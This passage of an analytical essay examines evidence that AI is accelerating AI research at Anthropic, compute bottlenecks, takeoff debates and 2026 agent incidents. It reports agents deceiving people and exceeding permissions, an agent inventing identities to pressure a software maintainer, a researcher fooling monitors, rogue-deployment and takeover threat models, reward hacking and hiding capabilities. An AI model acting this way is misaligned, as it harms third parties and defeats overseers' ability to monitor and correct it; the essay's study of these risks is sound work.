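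The estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is most affected by this. One published argument for it, which Rodriguez describes, is that progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours at a time. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration. METR's case for AI as the main cause relies more on the faster pace having lasted, and much of the reasoning behind that is hidden.

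Even the full evidence was hard to interpret. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Does the rest of the field show the same thing?

Lorica reports that the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or that its earlier models may have been less closely tuned to the benchmarks than theirs. Catching up would matter less for the self-improvement scenario, because a company can often copy an idea much faster than anyone could discover it.

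Some public evidence supports METR's result. According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check it with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, and came away convinced.

Epoch AI's April 2026 study used data from many companies and found acceleration on three of its four measures. Separate straight-line trends for reasoning models and other models fitted those three measures best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

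This result suggests a cause other than AI doing research. Around the time reasoning models appeared, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models spend more compute on each answer. So a new method that people invented could have produced the faster trend without any help from AI. METR's comparison partly avoids this problem, since its baseline runs to October 2025 and includes about a year of reasoning models. But a faster trend alone is weak evidence of what caused it.

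Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in real research. Using data from inside OpenAI, Naam finds that the length of real tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than prominent forecasts had implied. Naam compared progress with forecasts, whereas METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so both could be right. Still, Naam's finding is a reason to expect smaller gains in real work than on benchmarks. A study in METR's *Notes* found a similar gap in March 2026. Software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code written by AI agents that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

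Industry-wide measures can also mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total increased, the combined growth rate would have risen towards tenfold even if neither company had sped up.

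### Why people misjudge their own speed-up

Anthropic's employees reported a far larger effect than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, users of Claude Mythos 5 had reported about half that. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

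People can even be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In a randomised trial, METR gave experienced programmers tasks on software they knew well and allowed AI tools on only some of the tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use the AI tools of early 2025, yet they thought AI was making them faster. Today's models are far better, so the 19% slowdown is out of date, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on people's impressions.

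The follow-up trial may instead have greatly underestimated the speed-up from AI. METR (2026) recruited 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, but AI had become so useful that the trial no longer captured a fair sample of their work. Programmers who expect to gain most from AI have the most reason to avoid a study that might forbid it, or to withhold the tasks where AI would help most.

It is also unclear what people mean by such numbers. Suppose an employee uses AI to make ten charts in one morning, when each would have taken a day by hand. If the employee wouldn't have bothered to make most of them without AI, the speed-up in making charts is much larger than the gain in useful research.

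Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a stricter definition. AI makes employees four times as productive if Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI assistance but technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including thinking and attending meetings. By that definition, the paper considers Anthropic's reported fourfold gain in April 2026 very unlikely and guesses that the true multiplier was about 1.55.

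Companies can also misread their surveys. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic used the survey to argue that risk was low, so weak self-reports can lead people to underestimate risk as well as overestimate it.

### Eight times as much code

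Counting finished work avoids some of these problems. *When AI builds itself* describes how Anthropic hands a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much finished code per day into the shared version that everyone uses as they did in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) argued that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

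A simple model shows how eight times as much code can lead to only a little more than twice as much research output. Suppose a researcher's output is the square root of code multiplied by other work, such as choosing questions and interpreting results. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. If code matters less and output rises only with its cube root, output doubles.

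Suppose instead that every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and that researchers used to spend half their time on each. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. As a commenter on Kwa's post noted, this model can't produce an eightfold rise in code unless people waste some of it or use their time badly. So either extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work, or much of the new code is worth less than the old.

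Another comment described the second possibility, in which a product team can now test many more ideas in code but finds good ones about as often as before. The increase in code would then greatly overstate the team's progress, because it would only show that ideas had become easier to test.

Kwa noted that colleagues at METR disagreed with the modelling assumptions and the conclusion. The disagreement is hard to settle by counting code, because the answer depends on how valuable the extra code is. Kwa's figure is also for individual researchers, who could each double their output while all waiting for the same computers.

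### A contest with public records

The NanoGPT speedrun provides evidence that anyone can examine. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same type of hardware. By the end of 2025, they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under three. Each record comes with its code, so others can repeat the run and see which change made the difference.

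METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026) examines what public contests can reveal about the acceleration of AI research, and separates people's contributions from those of AI agents. These contests are closer to AI research than an ordinary programming benchmark is, since contestants have to find better ways to train a model. The results are also public, unlike most of the evidence from Anthropic.

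But an agent can help set a record without speeding up research much. If a person would have found the same improvement a week later, the agent advanced progress by only a week. Improvements also get harder to find as the training time falls, so research effort could increase a lot while records continue at the same pace. And the model is tiny by current standards. Some methods that train it faster won't help a large model, and the hardest problems in training large models may not arise at this scale.

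### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI research makes two years of progress in one, whether the company observes this speed-up or expects it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development more closely by the time it reaches this threshold.

In August 2026, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

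In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, and that the public report had understated how much AI was speeding up AI research.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its report, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The statement therefore shows that the company expected progress to at least double in speed soon enough that it applied its own policy, but doesn't independently confirm that this had already happened.

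### When experiments set the pace

A 12-fold gain in productivity and a doubling in the pace of progress can both be true if employees spend much of their time waiting. Suppose 40% of the time on a research project goes on waiting for experiments, and AI makes the remaining 60% ten times as fast. The project now takes

0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46

of its original time, so it goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI reduced everything except the waiting to zero, the project would still take 0.4 of its original time. The speed-up can therefore never exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5.

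If waiting took up the same 40% of the project's original time, employees who worked 6 times as fast would make the project twice as fast. Doubling their speed to 12 times would make it about 2.2 times as fast, a further gain of only about 11%. Waiting could therefore explain the gap between Anthropic's polls and its benchmark gains, but the polls may simply be wrong.

The share of research time spent waiting for experiments can shrink, though. Researchers with more time to think can design smaller experiments, drop unpromising ones sooner and make better use of each result. They can also run several experiments at once and work on something else while they wait. Available compute then becomes the limit, and AI models doing research also run on that compute. A developer that runs more copies of a model to think about experiments has fewer chips left for the experiments themselves.

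METR looked for limits on compute, data and algorithmic progress and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, so it was not confident about this. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes. (RSI is recursive self-improvement.)

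### Can researchers replace compute?

The example with 40% waiting assumes that no amount of thinking can replace an experiment. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one eventually limits the result.

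The table shows how much faster research would go with more researchers but the same amount of compute. It uses a standard formula that gives the two equal weight.

| Increase in researchers | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.998 times | 32 times | 266 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute (*σ*) is 0.5, even unlimited AI researchers could at most double the speed of research, whereas no such limit exists at *σ* = 2. A software-only intelligence explosion is therefore much harder if researchers and compute are complements (*σ* < 1).

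Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative costs of the two changed. If a company buys far more compute per researcher when compute becomes relatively cheap, that suggests compute can do some of the researchers' work.

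Two models fitted to the data gave opposite answers. The first counted compute in the ordinary way and gave a *σ* of about 2.6, which makes the two inputs good substitutes. The second accounted for the increasing compute needed to run experiments at the scale of the largest AI models, which kept growing. It gave a *σ* of about zero, which makes the inputs strong complements.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose a company's compute per researcher and the size of its largest training run both grow 100-fold over several years. If we count raw compute, each researcher has 100 times as much, and the company seems to have replaced researchers with compute. If we instead count the full-scale experiments that compute can run, each researcher has only as many as before, and the company seems to have kept researchers and compute in fixed proportion.

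Which count is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. AI researchers can do a great deal with limited compute if methods that work on small models nearly always work on large ones, but not if important effects appear only at full scale. The truth is probably somewhere in between and varies with the kind of research. A trick that makes code run faster is easy to test on a small scale, but a new way of training a model to plan over several weeks may not be.

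We can't tell from the data which of the models is right. There are few observations, from only four companies, and they come from a period when people did nearly all the research. Companies also had other reasons to buy compute, such as a belief that bigger AI models would sell better. The compute bottleneck therefore remains about as uncertain as before, though the measurements show which experiments would help to resolve it.

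In July 2026, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new paper in a note for METR, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The paper models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough to sustain the acceleration by itself. As in the growth models described earlier, this requires AI's help to grow faster than the difficulty of further improvements.

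In the example with 40% waiting, a loop could meet this condition at first and fail it later. Suppose each round of improvement makes AI twice as good at speeding up everything except the waiting, and each round takes 20% more research than the one before. The first round raises the pace of research by 43%, the second by 27%, the third by 16% and the fourth by 9%. The first two gains are larger than 20%, so the rounds get shorter. After that, the rounds get longer, even though AI keeps improving.

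### What a doubled pace means for the scenario

With those invented figures, the acceleration ends when research is about twice as fast. A doubling like Anthropic's could therefore come from a loop that is just starting or one that is close to its limit. More measurements would distinguish the two, because the pace would keep rising in the first case and level off in the second. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had increased further in recent months, which favours the first case, but was unsure how much weight to give this.

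The doubling is good evidence that AI can noticeably speed up the development of better AI, which is one of the claims in the rogue self-improvement scenario. Sceptics who expected AI's help to stay negligible were wrong. But a single speed-up doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion has begun.

Within a few years, continued acceleration would produce much more progress than a single doubling. If Anthropic stayed at twice its old pace, it would make six years of progress at the old rate in the next three years. If its pace doubled again each year, to four and then eight times the old rate, it would make 14 years of progress. Rodriguez describes an even steeper path, in which two years of progress take six months, then three months and then six weeks. That path would soon reach the minimum generation time, since developers can't train and test a large model arbitrarily quickly.

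Six years of progress in three would be fast by any ordinary standard and could make a fast takeoff start sooner, but it would not itself be a fast takeoff.

The acceleration is also stronger evidence of progress in engineering than in research judgement, because METR measured well-specified tasks. If newer models still have the poor research judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found, AI could keep making experiments easier to set up without getting much better at deciding which ones to run.

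As Hall's view of learning would suggest, the improvement at Anthropic is happening in an organisation of people, models and computers, not in a model by itself. As AI takes over more of the work, people's role could shrink a great deal without any sudden change.

### What researchers expect

In August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's progress sped up, Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2025). Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewees broadly agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, mathematics and eventually AI development, and would gradually turn from assistants into independent developers. They disagreed about what would happen after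 that.

University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers use unreleased models every day, so they may know something the academics don't. They also work in places where people tend to believe in rapid progress, and many would profit from it. The interviews can't separate these explanations. METR's assessment suggests that inside knowledge mattered, because its staff expected much less acceleration before they saw Anthropic's data. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the AI systems best at coding and research for internal use, which would widen this gap in knowledge.

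Several forecasters changed their minds in November 2026. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Mowshowitz. Greenblatt said METR's report made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely. Shlegeris, also at Redwood, now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build it within a year. Both were reacting to the same findings, so their changes show how seriously well-informed people took the report but aren't separate evidence that it is right.

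Extrapolations from data give a similar range of dates. In February 2026, Kwa used a simple model, listed in METR's *Notes*, to predict that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's projection from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Todd's projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude has already taken over, which seems optimistic because people usually hand over the easiest tasks first.

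In December 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was sceptical because models learned so little on the job. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel announced a change of mind on 13 November 2026 in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

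AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. But mathematics is an imperfect guide to AI research, because a computer can check a proof immediately, while testing a new training method requires slow experiments.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, little more than two years away. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040, about ten years later than Patel's forecast, though the two forecasts concern somewhat different milestones.

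## Could one system outpace all others and act against its makers?

One project could get far ahead if its rivals failed to match its speed-up for a year or more. But so far, companies have adopted each other's new methods and released comparable models within months. AI agents have acted against their makers' wishes, but in the cases investigators have described, they were trying to finish a task, not to gain lasting power. People could also lose control of AI without any single system getting ahead.

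### Many small insights or a few deep ones?

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky was also about whether a single project could outpace everyone else. They debated this again in person in 2011, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects both exchanges.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

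The closest real case Hanson knew of was the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI to progress the same way, through many specialised improvements that rivals would copy or trade.

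Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights inside one system to matter more. He thought Engelbart's case differed from an AI's in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better text editor saves an engineer some time but doesn't make the engineer cleverer. An AI that found a better way to think could use it at once to look for the next improvement.

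Hanson also listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky agreed with all of them and added several of his own, so the two mainly disagreed about how strong each factor would be. The table applies some of these factors to the AI industry.

| Factor | Effect on a lead | AI industry since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information leaks | Reduces it | Rivals have copied major new methods within months |
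| Shared standards | Reduces it | Leading language models all use versions of the transformer |
| Firms that depend on one another | Reduces it | Anthropic has rented computing power from Google, a rival |
| Unequal resources | Increases it | Few companies can pay for the largest training runs |
| Cumulative advantage | Increases it | A company's models help to build their successors |

Hanson thought the gains from the farming and industrial revolutions had spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions because information had leaked more easily. Early in the history of life, by contrast, one form seems to have wiped out all trace of any other.

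### What the record since 2023 supports

The spread of reasoning models is good evidence for Hanson's view. OpenAI released its first one, o1, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model whose weights anyone could download. Today the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the best public models. The leading companies are also close to one another. When Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026, OpenAI released its own the same day.

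Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. One broad training method produced systems that could do many kinds of work, without an economy of separately built parts. Leading companies also do their own research with stronger models than the ones they sell, much as UberTool planned to do with its tools. Outsiders who compare only public models could therefore miss a large lead.

But UberTool could keep its best work private until it was ready to take over. AI companies need money from customers and investors to pay for the next training run, so they keep selling models that are only somewhat behind their best. Several companies are also following the same plan at once. The high cost of compute helps explain why there are a few leaders, rather than the one that Yudkowsky's argument suggests or the much larger number that Hanson's suggests.

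### Christiano's slower takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped invent training from human feedback, later took Hanson's side. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano predicted that world output would double over a full four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output was then doubling about every 25 years, or growing 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so his prediction implies an obvious economic boom before growth becomes explosive.

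Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of an invention usually exists before the version that changes the world. An AI that is mediocre at improving itself should likewise come before one that is great at it, and should already speed up progress. Many companies and governments would then have time to build such systems, and none would be likely to control the outcome alone. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

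Yudkowsky replied that some inventions have no useful precursor. For example, a slightly worse nuclear bomb would not work as a bomb. He also thought that smooth technical progress might not show up in economic statistics. Regulators could keep useful AI systems off the market for years, and a system with hostile aims could hide its abilities. If an AI doubles its ability every six months and needs four times its present ability to defeat its makers, its best plan is to appear harmless for a year.

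Christiano's views on timing have since moved towards Yudkowsky's. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* quotes Patel's summary that, without a slowdown, Christiano sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government arrives within a year. A four-year doubling of world output can't finish in that time. If such a system arrived that soon, either the economy would take years to catch up with the technology, as Yudkowsky suggested it might, or Christiano's old prediction would fail. Either way, the many rivals Christiano expected could still exist.

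### What becomes of a six-month lead

Suppose two companies progress at the same pace and one is six months ahead. The leader's models then become good enough to double its pace. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 24 months at the old pace. Its lead at the end of the year depends on what the follower does.

| When the follower's pace doubles | Lead after one year, in months of old-pace progress | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level |
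|---|---|---|
| Never | 18 | 18 months |
| When it reaches the level at which the leader sped up | 12 | 6 months |
| At the same time as the leader | 6 | 3 months |

In the middle case, the follower takes six months to reach the level at which the leader sped up. By then the leader has moved beyond that level by what would have been 12 months of progress at the old pace. Both companies now move at the doubled pace, so the lead stays at 12 months of progress. The follower is still six calendar months behind, but those six months now contain twice as much progress.

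The middle case seems most natural if the speed-up comes from the models themselves, since a rival with equally good models should get a similar boost. The last case is more likely if the speed-up comes from ideas or tools that both companies can use. The first case would persist only if the leader had something its rival couldn't copy, buy or rediscover.

Further acceleration would make even an ordinary lag matter. If both companies eventually moved at eight times the old pace and were still six months apart, the leader would be ahead by what used to be 48 months of progress. A lead of a few months could then become a larger gap in capability, as Ord warns. If progress instead levelled off, the follower would catch up.

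A project can lead its nearest rival without outpacing the rest of the world combined, which is what a unilateral takeoff would require. Suppose the leader owns a tenth of the world's AI chips and, because its models are better, gets twice as much research from each chip as everyone else does. It would do about 18% of the world's research. To match everyone else combined, it would need to get nine times as much from each chip as they do. This calculation assumes that research output can be added up, so it would understate the lead of a company whose models produced ideas that no number of weaker models could.

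A project could lose its lead to theft whether AI progress is fast or slow. Christiano says security at the leading companies is too weak, and that very powerful systems, or the techniques for building them, might leak if a company delayed deployment for safety reasons. Weak security makes it less likely that one project gets permanently ahead, but it also makes it harder for the leader to stop and check its work.

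Yudkowsky pointed out in the debate that several companies can use the same good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. This could turn a modest lead in ability into a lasting lead in computing power without any further insight.

### Would an AI want a better successor?

A system far ahead of all others isn't necessarily hostile. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson, who had at first used "unfriendly" to describe any competitor that came to dominate the rest. The usual argument for expecting hostility is that more resources and more ability help with almost any goal. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore try to get both, including by improving itself if it could.

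In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib turned this argument around. If people can't be sure that a more capable AI will share their aims, the AI can't be sure that its own successor will share them either. A successor with other aims would compete with it for resources and would probably win. An AI that understood this would have a good reason not to build one. (Salib uses words such as "fear" and "want" as shorthand for how a goal-seeking system would act.)

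Giving the successor the same training wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending wire because bending wire earned the rewards. It then trains a successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting clips from molten metal is quicker and learns to value casting. The first AI would consider this successor a failure because it doesn't value bending wire, even though it is better by the developers' measure.

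Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have seen it in simple systems. In one experiment, an agent learned to collect keys and open chests in a world where keys were scarce. When researchers moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it went on collecting all the keys, though half of them were useless.

Salib expects AI systems to become able first to recognise the danger of a successor, then to improve themselves, and last to make a successor share their aims. He expects this order because most people can understand the danger, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. His prediction that progress would level off near human ability, at least if the AIs could decide, depends on this order.

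One reply is that an AI could copy itself instead of changing itself, since exact copies have the same aims. Salib answers that copies become rivals if each one's aim refers to itself, as in "maximise the wire that I bend". He adds that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. His first objection doesn't apply to an AI that wants a result no matter who produces it. Such an AI could make as many copies as its hardware allowed, though they would share its blind spots.

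An AI that had solved alignment would have no reason to hold back either. Salib thinks this would be about as hard for a human-level AI as for people, so people would have a fair chance of solving it first. But the AI might not need a perfect solution. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) argues that small differences between an AI's values and ours might not be catastrophic, and that nobody knows how small the differences would need to be. The same applies to an AI and its successor. If a successor could achieve ten times as much and had an 80% chance of sharing the AI's aim, an AI that cared only about the average outcome would build it, because it could expect eight times its present results.

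The most serious weakness in Salib's argument is that developers decide whether to train the next model. If one model refuses to help, they can use another. An AI with its own aims would then have to choose between a successor it had influenced and one it hadn't, and it might well prefer to help. Salib accepts that people may continue AI progress anyway. He suggests that AIs might respond by secretly obstructing human research, which would slow a takeoff but is also what people fear from a rogue AI.

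No plateau has appeared so far. AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic, whose pace of improvement has roughly doubled. So models' possible reluctance has not slowed the research that developers are running. This doesn't refute Salib's argument, which is about systems that pursue their own aims, because today's models mostly do the research that people assign to them.

### What agents did in 2026

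For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the models plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company or kept it running against a serious effort to shut it down.

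The agents were much better at engineering than at stealth, strategic judgement or predicting what an opponent would do. They also wrote out their reasoning when they worked on hard tasks, which gave people a good chance of noticing a plan. A METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI disabled or fooled its monitoring systems with modest effort. But those systems would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes.

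On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. These findings describe models from early 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered that agents in its own cybersecurity exercise had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. AISI counted 19 such actions across ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to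 pressure its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Errors in the instructions also led some agents to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its intended scope. But agents sometimes went beyond that scope even when they had everything they needed.

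Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise and found that the model's justifications for this belief were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So its conduct wasn't simply the result of a mistaken belief. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problem was worse in Mythos 5.

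Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic replayed the worst run from a particular point, the model began the attack in 83% of attempts, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started after the model had failed at the exercise and was partway towards the attack, so the 83% doesn't estimate how often a new run would go wrong.

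### How far is this from a takeover?

AISI concluded that the agents did all this to solve the exercise. None of them tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. A rogue AI is one that pursues unintended aims and resists correction, and the agents fit this definition only in part. They pursued an assigned goal, but by means nobody had approved. They showed little resistance to correction, though one tried to make its activity look harmless when people questioned it.

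That motive could still become dangerous in a more capable system. An agent that will deceive a stranger to finish an exercise might deceive its operators to finish a larger project, particularly if they were about to stop it. It could do this without wanting power for its own sake. But an agent working on a task that lasts a few hours has little reason to secure resources for years, and nobody has shown that the agents in these incidents had any aim that outlasted the task.

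To take over, AI systems would have to keep running without permission, gain far more computing power, stay hidden or survive discovery, and defeat the institutions that tried to stop them. METR's study found that the models of early 2026 might manage the first of these on a small scale but would fail at the others.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki argue that each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. If five steps must all happen, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the overall chance is about 3%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 90% it is 59%. The incidents of 2026 are good evidence that the early steps can happen, but they provide much less evidence about the later steps, on which the overall chance also depends.

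### Christiano's warning

Christiano thinks the remaining steps could follow soon. In November 2026, he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety in Toronto, and said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president who wanted to stop them could not.

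Developers train models by rewarding high scores, so the models learn to get high scores, sometimes by cheating. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect. Christiano fears that more capable systems trained like this would treat human oversight as one more obstacle. He also expects AI to speed up AI research as sharply as it has sped up mathematics, which would leave little time to find a better training method.

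Christiano has no quantitative model behind his numbers and calls any figure a subjective opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he expects people to be more careful. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Over the next two months, he raised his probability that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data behind this estimate.

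Christiano's case is most convincing on training, because the incidents at AISI and the cheating that METR found fit it well. It is weaker on timing, because a takeover within a year or so requires research to accelerate sharply and the resulting systems to become good at strategy and concealment, and METR found agents weak at both in early 2026. That weakness might not last long. Christiano cited a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours each, and the share that AI did acceptably rose from under 2% to about 40% in a year.

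The warning doesn't depend on one system outpacing all others, since Christiano describes a swarm of AI systems. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that in four years there could be billions of systems that outperform the best people at everything. If many of them were trained in similar ways, they could share a fault even if rival companies had built them.

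### Losing control slowly

Christiano's most urgent scenario involves a rapid acceleration, but people could also lose control over decades. Grace distinguishes a sudden takeover from one in which AI systems gradually gain power and resources because they use both better than people do. The gradual takeover could happen without anyone releasing a rogue system.

Suppose a shipping company lets AI choose its routes, prices and suppliers. Its rivals, which still require a manager to approve every decision, lose business until they let AI decide too. After ten years, few people at any of these companies know how to run one without AI. Each company can still switch its systems off, but it would go bankrupt if it did so alone. If armies and government departments made similar choices, people could formally remain in charge of institutions that they no longer understood or could no longer overrule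 without serious harm.

Most of the pressure to use AI comes from competition. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano said he usually imagined a future in which groups keep competing economically and militarily, with AI systems doing more and more of their work. In Toronto, he added that refusing to use AI would carry its own risks when rivals were using it. He also expects that people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will need AI to check other AI.

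People can delegate to AI systems without losing control. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may still have the right to reverse a decision, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They would count a loss of control as permanent only if there were no realistic way to reverse it. A slow process also gives people many chances to notice what is happening, which a fast takeoff might not.

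Another reason for doubt, Grace argues, is that useful systems need not pursue goals single-mindedly. Buyers may prefer ones that don't, just as employers often prefer staff who reliably follow the rules to staff who will do anything for the company. AI systems could set prices or direct traffic throughout an economy without any of them seeking more control than the job requires. But what happened at AISI suggests that developers haven't yet reliably produced such systems, because the agents that persist longest at a hard problem are also the most useful as long as they stay within their limits.

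### Would Hall's organisations of AIs be safer?

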